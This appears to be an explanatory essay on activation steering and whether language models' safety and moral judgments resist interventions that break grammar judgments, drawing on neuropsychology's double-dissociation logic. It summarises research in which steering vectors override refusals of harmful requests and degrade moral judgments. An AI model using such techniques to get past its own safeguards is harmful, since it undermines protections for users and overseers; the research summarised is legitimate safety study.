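# What selective failure under steering reveals about how language models represent safety judgments

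## What does it mean to steer a model's judgment of safety or grammar?

Activation steering changes what a language model does by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. Researchers use it to reduce hallucinations, adjust a model's persona and turn refusals of dangerous requests on or off. They also use it to study how models work. If altering these numbers damages one ability but not another, the difference may be a clue to how the model produces each.

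Two such abilities are judging grammar (whether a sentence is well formed) and judging safety (whether a text or request is harmful). If steering breaks a model's grammar judgments but not its safety judgments, whether that means the model has dedicated machinery for safety depends on what steering does inside the model.

### The residual stream, directions and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up, and each layer adds a vector to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call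 the running sum the residual stream. Layers pass results to one another through the stream, which does no computing itself.

Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens, so that by the end of a sentence about abandoned children the last token's vector can carry information about "abandoned" and "children". An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one token's vector at a time, transforming what is already there. Writing h for the activation, meaning the value of the stream at some token, one layer does this:

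h after the layer = h before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Because everything is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component contributed, and they can take a contribution out.

A direction is a fixed vector in this space of activations. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as harmfulness can correspond to one direction, so that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation extends along it, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the associated behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that fails for some representations. It also cautions that a direction that turns refusal on and off may not be the model's only representation of refusal, and that other structures with the same effect may remain undiscovered.

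A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a particular behaviour. These components read and write the model's activations, and a direction is a feature of those activations. Two circuits with no components in common could write along the same direction, and one circuit could write along several. Steering changes the activations rather than the components, so a steering result alone is indirect evidence about circuits.

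### Eliciting and scoring a judgment

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) defines a judgment task as one where the model scores a text for quality, preference or correctness. The prompt can ask for a number on a scale or for a yes or no.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, had people and models rate the same sentences from −10 to +10, once for grammar and once for morality. People rated "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" 8.22 for grammar and −9.57 for morality. For a version full of errors, which begins "I abandons me childrens", their grammar rating dropped to −7.43, but their moral rating barely changed, to −8.78. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, separated grammar from morality less well than people did. It rated the correct sentence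 −3.77 for grammar, apparently because the sentence describes something terrible.

The second scale measures moral wrongness, which is only a stand-in for safety. A confession about a rest stop is morally damning but doesn't endanger its readers, and a neutrally worded question about synthesising a nerve agent is unsafe to answer even though it describes no wrongdoing. The closest experiments on selective failure mostly use moral ratings, so applying their results to safety judgments is partly an extrapolation.

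Researchers can turn the model's answer into a score in several ways. The simplest is to use the number or word it prints. Feldhus and colleagues instead compute an expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Suppose a model asked for a rating from 1 to 5 puts probability 0.6 on 1, 0.3 on 2 and 0.1 on 3. The expected rating is 1.5. If steering changes those probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the expected rating rises to 1.9, but the most likely answer is still 1, so recording only the printed answer would miss the change.

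Cho and colleagues score a whole set of sentences at once by correlating the model's ratings with human ratings. This measure can't detect an equal shift in every rating, because such a shift leaves the correlation unchanged.

The form of the question also affects the verdict. Feldhus and colleagues give Google's Gemma-3-12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rates their similarity 3 out of 5, but answers "No" when asked whether they are similar. A verdict can therefore go wrong when the model converts an intact assessment into the requested kind of answer.

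Judging a request harmful is also different from refusing it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal. Steering along the refusal direction tended to make the model refuse without reversing its judgment of harm. A model that stops refusing after an intervention may still judge the request harmful, so refusal rates can't be used to measure safety judgments.

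### The interventions, with numbers

The usual way to find a steering vector is a difference of means. Researchers collect texts that have a property and texts that lack it, run both sets through the model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean of h over texts with the property) − (mean of h over texts without it)

Cho and colleagues built their moral vector this way from 48 sentences about good deeds and 48 about bad ones, using the activation at each sentence's last token. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes both this method and an earlier one that subtracts the activations of a single pair of prompts. Averaging over many texts is safer because accidental differences in topic or length tend to cancel, but differences that run through the whole set remain. If all the bad deeds were also unusual, the vector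 would represent unusualness as well as badness.

Suppose a toy model has a residual stream with only two entries, and its average activation is (4, 5) on harmful texts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then v = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector v̂ in the same direction is (0.6, 0.8). If a new sentence has activation h = (2, 1), its amount of harm in this toy model is the projection h·v̂ = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The rest of the activation is at right angles to v̂, has length 1, and represents everything else the model has computed about the sentence.

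**Steering** replaces the activation h with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. With α = 1, the activation becomes (5, 5) and the amount of harm rises from 2 to 7. With α = −1, it becomes (−1, −3) and the amount falls to −3. For a given α, steering adds the same vector to every sentence's activation, however harmful the sentence is.

**Directional ablation** replaces h with h − (h·v̂)v̂. It removes the activation's component along v̂, here 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The size of this change depends on the sentence, so a sentence whose activation has a projection of 6 would lose three times as much.

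**Double ablation** subtracts the same part twice, h − 2(h·v̂)v̂, and gives (−0.4, −2.2). The amount along v̂ is now −2, the same size as before but with the opposite sign. This is a reflection, called the Householder transformation, which *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) uses as a starting point for editing activations because it preserves a vector's length. The name "double ablation" is a little misleading because it suggests a more thorough removal, although the operation keeps all the information.

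**Component ablation** disables a part of the network, such as an attention head. Suppose the activation (2, 1) is the sum of an embedding (0, 1), an attention head's output (1, 1) and an MLP's output (1, −1). Setting the head's output to zero leaves (1, 0) if the MLP's output stays the same. In a real network, the MLP's output would usually change too, because its input includes the head's output.

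| Intervention on h = (2, 1) | Result | Amount along v̂ | Amount at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Steering, α = 1 | (5, 5) | 7 | 1 |
| Steering, α = −1 | (−1, −3) | −3 | 1 |
| Directional ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |
| Double ablation | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | 1 |
| Component ablation of the head | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Component ablation is less selective than the operations on v̂, as the last column shows. Those operations leave the rest of the activation unchanged, at least at the layer where they act. Switching off a head removes its entire output, whatever information it carries.

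These interventions also answer different questions. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to induce a behaviour, and ablating it gives evidence about whether it is necessary. Double ablation fits neither description well because it reverses the signal instead of removing it. This is a harder test than ablation, so a judgment that fails it might still have survived the signal's removal. Comparing two judgments fairly also requires a common measure of the intervention's strength, or dose. Setting α to 1 for both does not guarantee equal doses, because a grammar vector and a harm vector can have very different lengths.

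### The puzzle and three explanations

Suppose a researcher steers a model while it rates sentences like the one about the rest stop. Its grammar ratings stop tracking the errors, but its harm ratings still distinguish abandoned children from, say, a donated kidney. This is selective failure, in which an intervention disrupts one judgment but not another.

Cho and colleagues report that ablating the moral vector affected the other judgments more than ablating the other vectors affected moral ratings. But ablating the moral vector brought the grammar ratings *closer* to human ones. Double ablation of the moral vector also cut the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B. Single ablation had no reliable effect on the moral ratings, which puzzled the researchers. They suggested, without testing it, that morality might be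 "more redundantly or strongly represented". Those are two different hypotheses, and there is a third that goes beyond both.

The third explanation is **separate circuitry**, in which safety and grammar judgments each depend on some components that the other does not. On this account, the intervention damaged components specific to grammar judgments but missed those specific to safety judgments. Some other intervention should then disrupt safety judgments while leaving grammar judgments intact. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation and have long used it to argue that the brain handles two abilities separately.

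**Redundancy** means that several components can each support the same judgment, so losing one has little effect. Imagine a model that answers "harmful" whenever the total along the harm direction exceeds 1, with three attention heads that each add 2 units. A researcher can switch off any two heads without changing the answer, which changes only when all three are off. All three heads might also support grammar judgments, with grammar relying mainly on one of them.

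The remaining possibility is that both judgments use the same circuitry, but the safety judgment has a wider **decision margin**, the distance between the model's internal score and the point at which its verdict would change. Suppose each verdict flips when its score drops below zero, and a slightly awkward sentence about a bombing scores 6 for harm and 1 for being ungrammatical. An intervention that subtracts 2 from both scores leaves 4 and −1, which flips the grammar verdict but not the safety verdict. An intervention more than three times as large would flip the safety verdict too.

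The last two explanations overlap, because three heads writing 2 units each can produce a score of 6. A researcher can tell them apart by switching off components one at a time. Switching off a head removes the whole score if it depends on that head alone, but only a third of it if it is spread over three heads. Steering can't distinguish the two cases because it acts on the sum in the residual stream, which is 6 in both.

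## Which experiments find safety or moral judgments harder to corrupt than grammar judgments?

The best evidence that moral judgments are harder to corrupt than grammar judgments comes from Cho and colleagues. Many of the models they tested misjudged the grammar of sentences that they rated accurately for morality. But the moral content of the sentences caused these errors, even before the activations were modified. Reversing the moral vector hurt moral ratings but improved grammar ratings, which is close to the opposite of what we would expect if steering corrupted grammar judgments more easily.

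The judgments of language models used as safety judges are also hard to change, at least by rewriting the definition of safety in the prompt. But several research groups have used steering to shift moral judgments, or behaviour close to them. None of that work measured grammar judgments.

### The same sentences, rated for morality and for grammar

Cho and colleagues needed sentences whose moral and grammatical quality were unrelated. They used 17 first-person sentences, seven about good deeds, three about neutral ones and seven about bad ones. They wrote each in four versions with increasing numbers of errors, for a total of 68. One neutral sentence is "I took the elevator instead of climbing the stairs", and the version with the most errors is "I takes elevators instead climb them stair yesterday mornings quickly". About 41 native English speakers rated each sentence for morality, and about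 as many others rated it for grammar. The average morality and grammar ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of .05.

The models got nearly the same instructions as the people. Each model rated ten randomly chosen sentences at a time, on one scale at a time, and the researchers repeated this 100 times with a new random selection each time. The table shows nine of the more than 30 models. For a model that rates as people do, the last column should be close to .05.

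| Model | Moral ratings with human moral ratings | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | .91 | .48 | .37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .97 | .72 | .45 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .98 | .84 | .37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .98 | .80 | .40 |
| Mistral Small 24B | .98 | .92 | .13 |
| Qwen3 32B | .98 | .95 | .04 |
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .70 | .56 |
| GPT-5.4 | .99 | .96 | .07 |
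| Claude Opus 4.6 | .98 | .98 | .06 |

Moral ratings closely matched human ones in every chat model; the lowest match was .91, for Gemma 2 9B. But Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings matched human ones only moderately, and they also rose and fell with how virtuous the deed was.

Moral content shifted grammar ratings in 20 of 31 models (at p < .05, without correcting for the number of tests). In a separate test of the same models, grammatical errors shifted moral ratings in none.

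Cho and colleagues conclude that moral content sways grammar judgments in most open-weight models but not in closed ones. That largely holds for recent closed models, but GPT-3.5, an old closed model from OpenAI, showed the strongest effect of any chat model in their results. Some open models, such as Qwen3 32B, hardly show it. The number of parameters didn't predict the effect (r = .03), but models from the same family tended to resemble one another, so the researchers suspect that something in how each developer trains its models causes it.

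In Qwen2.5 7B, moral and grammar ratings still had a correlation of .49 after controlling for perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. This control matters because terrible deeds and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual, so a model could give low ratings to any improbable text without morality affecting its grammar ratings.

Another test used sentences about pleasant and unpleasant events with no moral content, such as finding a decomposing rat behind a cupboard. In the 11 models with a significant moral effect, pleasantness correlated with grammar ratings at .18 on average, compared with .37 for morality. So unpleasantness may account for a little of the moral effect, but probably not most of it.

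The most useful check here varied how the models answered. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning before each rating, the effect disappeared in all 11 models. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between moral and grammar ratings fell from .48 to .16, whereas adding a few worked examples to the prompt instead raised it to .72. These models evidently can tell that a sentence about abandoned children is well formed, but the deed affects their grammar rating when they have to give a number straight away.

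### Was the moral scale just easier?

A rater could reach a correlation of .97 without any fine moral judgment, because 14 of the 17 deeds are plainly good or plainly bad. Scoring the 17 error-free sentences 1 for a good deed, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a bad one gives a correlation of .98 with the average human moral ratings, about as high as the best models'.

Judging grammar requires finer distinctions. People rated sentences with a single error about 1 on average, near the middle of the scale, and the averages for individual sentences ranged from −2.73 to 8.56. The sentence rated 8.56 was "I sell counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients", which the study counts as having one error although it is grammatical. Some of the gap between .97 and .72 may therefore come from the choice of sentences.

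One comparison in Cho and colleagues' appendices exposes both judgments to the same disturbance, a change in the nine other sentences that accompany a sentence in its batch. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings of a given sentence had a standard deviation of 1.25 points across batches, compared with 2.70 for its grammar ratings. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 0.58 and 1.51. Grammar was the less stable judgment in all 30 models they list, including those whose grammar ratings showed no moral pull.

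This is decent evidence, from the whole range of models, that moral ratings are steadier than grammar ratings. It doesn't show why, because most of the moral ratings are near an end of the scale, where they have less room to move.

### What happened when the researchers reversed the vectors

Cho and colleagues ran the activation experiments on three small open models, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B. They built a grammar vector from simple contrasts such as "I go to the store everyday" and "I goes to the store everyday", and an economic vector from expensive and cheap objects. The moral vector was built from first-person accounts of deeds, which closely resemble the test sentences. The sentences used for the grammar vector are shorter and plainer than the test sentences, so it may fit the task less well.

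Before intervening, they measured each test sentence's projection onto each vector. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, projections onto the moral and grammar vectors had a correlation of .75, although the sentences' moral and grammatical quality are unrelated. Moral content affected both projections there, while the number of errors affected only the projection onto the grammar vector.

The number of errors significantly affected the moral amount in 14 of the 27 layers reported for this model, though usually much less than moral content did. Yet errors had no detectable effect on the model's moral ratings. So grammar does affect activations along the moral vector, but that effect disappears before the model gives its answer.

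The researchers then intervened at one layer at a time, at every token, while the model rated sentences. They used double ablation because single ablation had proved unreliable. They counted a change as real only if it differed from both the model's normal performance and the change on an unrelated task, rating the size of animals.

| Vector reversed | Effect on moral ratings | Effect on grammar ratings |
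|---|---|---|
| Moral | Less like human ratings (.92 to .68 in Qwen2.5 7B) | More like human ratings |
| Grammar | Weaker than the moral vector's effect on grammar | Less like human ratings |

Reversing the moral vector also improved price ratings. Cho and colleagues tested this on a second set of 68 sentences, in which someone does a good or bad deed near a cheap or expensive object, and asked the model what the object was worth. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation with real prices rose from .20 to .55 at the best layer. Reversing the economic vector had no detectable effect on the price ratings, perhaps because they were so poor to begin with. None of the vectors affected ratings of animal size, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather. An earlier version of the paper, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, covered only morality and grammar and reported the same improvement in grammar ratings.

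The fall from .92 to .68 is smaller than one might expect from a reversal. If the moral rating depended entirely on the amount along this vector, flipping the sign would make the model rate abandoning one's children as good and donating a kidney as bad, and the correlation would drop to about −.92. It stayed strongly positive, so either the model gets most of its moral information from elsewhere in the activation, or later layers restore what the intervention disturbed, or the vector is a poor estimate of the direction the model uses. I think this modest drop is better evidence that moral judgments are hard to corrupt than the .97 is.

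The improvement in grammar is also odd, because reversing a moral bias need not make grammar ratings more accurate. Suppose a model's grammar rating is g + 0.5m, where g is the sentence's grammatical quality, m is its moral value, and the moral vector contributes all of the 0.5m. Reversing the vector gives g − 0.5m. The model would now mark down the kidney donor's grammar instead of the bad parent's, but because m is unrelated to g, the correlation with human grammar ratings would not change.

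An improvement makes sense if some of the moral signal reaches the rating by another route. If the vector carries 0.3m and another route carries 0.2m, reversing the vector's share leaves −0.3m + 0.2m = −0.1m, so most of the interference cancels out. The reversed activations may also be so unusual that later layers can't pick up the moral signal at all. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, it doesn't show that removing moral information repairs the model's grammar ratings, because double ablation reverses that information instead of removing it.

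The result in the bottom left cell of the table is the closest match to the puzzle. Cho and colleagues call this asymmetry reassuring and suggest that training may put more weight on morality, but they didn't test that. The result is weak evidence that morality is special, because a vector built to represent grammar should damage grammar most. The researchers also didn't equalise the strength of the two interventions, which could produce an asymmetry by itself.

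All of this concerns moral ratings, not safety ratings.

### Safety judges that keep to their own definition

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) examines safety verdicts themselves. The researchers tested 13 language models as safety judges, which read a user's request and a written definition of what counts as unsafe, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". Developers had trained three of the models specifically for this job. The researchers tried to steer the judges by changing the definition in the prompt, without altering the models' activations.

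One new definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another, stricter than the original, made any mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, even a request for resources on self-harm. On 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, following the new definitions would have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average. Leaving the definition out made almost no difference to their accuracy, so they were probably applying a standard they had learned in training.

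Next, the researchers kept the definitions but removed every mention of safety, so the judges sorted requests into "1" and "2" by the same criteria. The judges responded to the changed definitions more than twice as strongly as before, though they still didn't follow them fully. This rules out the simplest explanation for the resistance, that the judges couldn't understand the new definitions or recognise the content. The resistance appears when the model has to call a request safe or unsafe.

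Alloula and colleagues also tried an absurd definition, under which only ball sports are unsafe. Most judges applied it without a mistake, but Anthropic's Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya model misjudged between 15% and 45% of the requests that were dangerous in the ordinary sense and therefore safe under the absurd rule. The judges used new facts more readily than new definitions. When a request contained slang from after their training, a short explanation of the slang improved their scores by about 10% on average.

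There are two problems with reading this as another form of the puzzle, in which safety judgments resist pressure that changes other judgments. The first is that the pressure came through the prompt. A model may have learned to distrust instructions that redefine safety, since people who want dangerous answers write such instructions, but that distrust would not protect it against a vector added to its activations.

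The other problem is that the researchers compared safety verdicts with arbitrary labels. A model has no learned tendency about what to call "1", as it does about grammar. If the researchers had told the judges to count double negatives as correct English, their grammar verdicts might also have been hard to change.

### Steering that does move moral judgments

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) had no trouble steering moral judgments in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, which suggests that these judgments aren't generally hard to steer. They used moral foundations theory, which divides human morality into concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they built a difference-of-means vector from about 200 short scenarios. They added the vector at one layer while a model filled in a questionnaire about moral values, and varied its strength in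 proportion to the size of the model's activations.

The experiment covered 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, giving 70 pairings of a model with a moral concern. In 68 of them, the questionnaire score changed almost linearly with steering strength. Adding the vector raised the score, and subtracting it lowered the score. There was no sign of a range of steering strengths over which the answers stayed stable before they began to change.

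That result should be discounted somewhat. The researchers chose each model's layer by looking for a clean response to steering, so they showed that moral answers can be moved from a well-chosen layer, not that they move easily. They also used expected ratings, which pick up smaller shifts than printed answers do. A general question about the importance of loyalty has no correct answer, so a model's response to it may be easier to shift than its judgment about selling fake cancer drugs.

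The difference in scoring largely explains why this result seems to conflict with the steadiness that Cho and colleagues found. If steering shifts every rating by the same amount, the average score changes but the correlation with human ratings doesn't. The same model could therefore look easy to steer when measured by its average score and immovable when measured by correlation.

Yu and colleagues also compared models before and after the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. If training on morality protects moral judgments, the assistants should be harder to steer. This was true of the Qwen models, whose responses to steering were two to four times weaker than those of the untuned versions. But Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B became easier to steer, with Mistral's response growing from 0.13 to 2.62.

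*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) measured preferences by repeatedly offering Google's Gemma 3 27B two tasks, recording which it chose to do, and calculating a score for how much it favoured each task. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts those scores from the model's activations. The direction the probe uses is their preference vector. They added this vector to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from those for the other's. Depending on the strength and sign, this moved the chance that the model would pick the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

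Gilg and colleagues report that steering along the same vector also overrode refusals of harmful requests and suppressed the model's flagging of ethical problems in long prompts. Steering did make these safety behaviours fail, but refusing or flagging something isn't the same as judging it.

Their other results show how much preference and judgment can differ. They used the probe to score matched harmful and harmless replies that they gave the model. Normally the harmless replies scored 4.52 higher on the probe's scale. After a prompt telling the model to play an evil character, the harmful ones scored 1.15 higher. The prompt evidently changed what the model favoured, but an evil character can know that a deed is harmful and like it for that reason. The steering results also come from a single model. In the much larger Qwen 3.5 122B, the researchers found no comparable effect on its choices.

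In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) report the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the view that moral judgments resist steering. They steered three small models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, towards one goal at a time and measured what else changed. One measure was commonsense morality, the share of short ethical dilemmas in which the model picks the answer that people had marked as morally correct. Steering that suppressed refusals often lowered this share, by up to 26%.

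Here the vector was meant to change refusal, and the damage to moral judgments was a side effect. Robust moral judgments should withstand such side effects. The 26% figure is the worst case among many combinations of model and method. Social behaviours such as flattering the user or recommending particular brands deteriorated by up to 76%.

Moral judgments broke here but mostly survived in Cho and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the interventions differed. One of Siu and colleagues' steering methods removes a direction at every layer, so later layers have little chance to repair the damage, whereas Cho and colleagues intervened at one layer at a time. The dilemmas may also be less clear-cut than donating a kidney or attacking a crowd.

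The scoring method matters here too. A model that has lost its tendency to refuse might become more likely to call any action acceptable, which would lower its accuracy even if it still ranked the actions correctly from best to worst.

### The exact pattern has no direct support here

None of these experiments shows safety ratings surviving an intervention on the activations that breaks grammar ratings in the same model. The puzzle rests on related experiments, each of which omits part of that comparison. Cho and colleagues compared morality with grammar but didn't ask about safety. Alloula and colleagues asked about safety but had no grammar task, and they steered the model through the prompt rather than its activations. The groups that damaged moral judgments by steering activations didn't check whether grammar judgments would have broken sooner.

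A fair comparison would need an intervention aimed at neither judgment, since a grammar or moral vector should damage the judgment it targets. The economic vector in Cho and colleagues' experiments is the only such intervention that anyone has tested on both moral and grammar ratings. But reversing it didn't disturb even the model's ratings of prices, so stable moral ratings under it are only weak evidence that moral judgments are hard to corrupt.

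## What does a double dissociation establish in lesion neuropsychology?

Some patients with brain damage lose one ability but keep another, and neuropsychologists want to know whether the two abilities depend on different systems. One such patient is weak evidence that they do, because the lost ability may just be more fragile. Finding a second patient with the opposite pattern establishes a double dissociation, which makes separate systems more likely but doesn't prove they exist.

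A model whose grammar judgments fail while its safety judgments stay intact resembles the first patient. The experiments with moral and grammar vectors come close to showing a double dissociation, but only for moral ratings, and they reveal more about the information in a model's activations than about its components.

### Teuber's argument and two patients

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in a 1955 review, which *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) examines closely. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, made it harder to tell things apart by sight. Teuber argued that showing this deficit was specific to vision also required a second lesion, elsewhere in the brain, that impaired touch and spared sight. Finding only that the temporal-lobe damage spared touch would not be enough, since sight might simply be more vulnerable to damage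 there.

The best-known pair of patients, HM and KF, had memory problems. Surgeons had removed parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of HM's brain. A severe head injury had damaged KF's left parietal lobe, which is higher up and further back.

| Patient | Repeating digits (short-term memory) | Learning new material (long-term memory) |
|---|---|---|
| HM | Normal: six digits forwards, five backwards | Impaired: could not retain new events |
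| KF | Impaired: given two digits, recalled only the first | Normal score on a test of learning word pairs |

In the 1960s, most psychologists thought that information reached long-term memory by passing through short-term memory. That theory could explain how HM's short-term memory survived damage to his long-term memory, but not how KF's long-term memory could work normally when his short-term memory was damaged. When the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described KF to her colleague Tim Shallice, he told her that such a patient was theoretically impossible.

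KF's single dissociation was more informative than HM's because the leading theory ruled out KF's. Chater doubts that double dissociation works as a general principle. He likewise argues that researchers should judge each pattern of deficits on its merits, and notes that even a single dissociation can challenge a particular theory.

Teuber's definition required the two patients to have lesions in different places. Later cognitive neuropsychologists, who study the mind's components rather than their location in the brain, dropped that requirement.

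### When one system is enough

In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), Shallice used the term "resource artefact" for the main alternative explanation of a single dissociation. Suppose one system performs two tasks, and Task I needs 30% of its capacity while Task II needs 70%. Damage that leaves 50% will impair only Task II. Shallice's example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This difference alone doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for rare words.

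Adding a second patient doesn't automatically solve the problem. Suppose performance on Task I holds up well under moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on Task II declines steadily. Two patients with different amounts of damage to the same system could then get these scores out of 100:

| Patient | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| A, with 40% of capacity lost | 95 | 60 |
| B, with 80% of capacity lost | 5 | 20 |

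Patient A does better on Task I than on Task II, and patient B does better on Task II than on Task I. B is worse than A on both tasks, as we would expect of someone with more damage to the same system, even though the pattern looks like a double dissociation.

Shallice's solution was to compare the patients on each task, instead of comparing the tasks within each patient. Patient A must outscore patient B on Task I, and B must outscore A on Task II. A single resource can't produce this crossed pattern if having more of it never lowers a score. Write r(A) and r(B) for the amount that each patient has left:

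A outscores B on Task I, so r(A) > r(B)

B outscores A on Task II, so r(B) > r(A)

Patient HM repeated digits better than patient KF, but KF was better at learning. If both tasks depended on a single resource, and more of it improved performance on both, each patient would need to have more of it than the other, which is impossible. This argument works even if one task is harder, the tests use different scales or one patient has more damage. That makes it useful for steering experiments, where researchers struggle to match the strength of two interventions.

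*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a similar proof for measures of what people see. The proof requires both measures to change in a known direction as the underlying signal gets stronger. A single signal that helps one task and harms the other could make the scores diverge by itself.

*Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* attributes a way around this problem to the psychologists Dunn and Kirsner. They looked for a "reversed association", in which two scores move in opposite directions in one comparison and in the same direction in another. A single signal cannot produce both patterns if its effect on each task, whether helpful or harmful, always runs in the same direction.

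Ruling out a single resource doesn't establish separate systems without several further assumptions about brains. One is that the mind has fairly independent components, which critics have disputed at length, according to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*. Researchers also assume that damage removes components without creating new ones, and that the two patients' minds had the same components before their injuries. Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, acknowledges that differences between patients before injury, or reorganisation of the brain after it, could mislead researchers. He argues that these problems are probably not critical, because theories based on patients tend to agree with theories based on healthy people.

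### How big does the difference have to be?

Shallice distinguished three types of dissociation. In a classical dissociation, the patient performs normally on one task and far below normal on the other. In a strong dissociation, both scores are below normal, but one is much worse. A trend dissociation is a smaller difference between two impaired scores. Shallice relied on the classical and strong types because they are less prone to artefacts.

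These definitions don't specify what counts as "normal" or "much worse". Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues complain in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* that researchers often judge scores to be high or low subjectively, without calculating how likely such a pattern is to occur by chance. A patient who scores just below the cut-off on one task and just above it on another would seem to have a dissociation, although the scores hardly differ.

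The psychologists John Crawford and Paul Garthwaite developed statistical criteria for single patients to deal with this. A patient must score significantly below healthy people on Task X, and the difference between the patient's scores on X and Y must be unusual compared with the same difference in healthy people. *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations* calls the dissociation classical if the score on Y is normal and strong if that score is also significantly low.

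The comparison group is often small, so its average and spread are only estimates. If z is the number of standard deviations between the patient's score and the average of n healthy people, the test for a deficit is:

t = z / √((n + 1)/n)

An early version of the test for a difference also uses r, the correlation between the two tasks among healthy people:

t = (z for X − z for Y) / √((2 − 2r)(n + 1)/n)

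Crawford and Garthwaite's later Revised Standardized Difference Test handles the uncertainty in the standard deviations better, but the idea is the same. Suppose a patient scores 2 standard deviations below the average of 20 healthy people on X and 0.5 below it on Y. The first formula gives t = −1.95 for X, a significant deficit on a one-tailed test, while the score on Y is normal. If r = 0.5, the second formula gives t = −1.46, which falls short of the two-tailed threshold of 2.09. If r = 0.8, it gives t = −2.31, which is significant, because a difference of this size is less common among healthy people when their scores on the two tasks are more strongly correlated.

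*On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia* describes two people with lifelong difficulty recognising faces who scored in the normal range on several tests with objects. Under the second criterion, the researchers still had to check whether the difference between performance with faces and with objects was abnormally large, and they concluded that the study showed no dissociation.

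The method also works poorly when healthy people make almost no mistakes, because their scores then barely vary. *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia*, which covers tasks as easy as repeating words, uses Fisher's exact test for such tasks instead. Moral ratings that correlate at .98 with human ratings pose a similar difficulty.

### Proof or best explanation?

Teuber wrote that double dissociation was "what is needed for conclusive proof" that a deficit was specific. If he meant logical proof, he was wrong, because a crossed pattern can arise without a separate system for each task. Two systems might contribute to both tasks, with Task I relying more on one and Task II more on the other. Partial damage to one system or the other would then produce opposite patterns. Researchers have since found further counterexamples in artificial neural networks.

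Davies argues that cognitive neuropsychologists never needed a logical guarantee because they use inference to the best explanation, as other scientists do. They ask which theory best accounts for the double dissociation and everything else they know, and accept that a better theory may appear later. The neuropsychologist Max Coltheart had taken the same view in 2001.

Bayes' theorem shows how much such evidence can achieve:

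new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if there are two systems / probability of the evidence if there is one)

Davies illustrates this with an imaginary brain that has only two locations. If one system performs both tasks, he supposes, the chance that two patients will show a double dissociation is 0.001. If there are two systems, there is an even chance that they are in separate locations. In that case, a double dissociation has a probability of 0.1 when the patients' lesions are in different places and zero when they are in the same place. If the systems are both spread across the whole brain, the probability is 0.001 again. With no information about the lesions, the overall probability given two systems is:

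½ × 0.001 + ½ × (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0) = 0.0255

The evidence is therefore 25.5 times as likely with two systems as with one. But if other findings had already made two systems 100 times less likely than one, the odds would still be about four to one against two systems. Learning that the patients' lesions were in different places raises the ratio from 25.5 to 50.5, so Teuber's requirement about location was useful even for researchers who care only about the mind.

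A missing double dissociation is not strong evidence against separate systems either. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes researchers who systematically damaged a simple electrical system and concluded that double dissociations typically fail to reveal modules even in a system that has them.

### Grammar fails and safety holds

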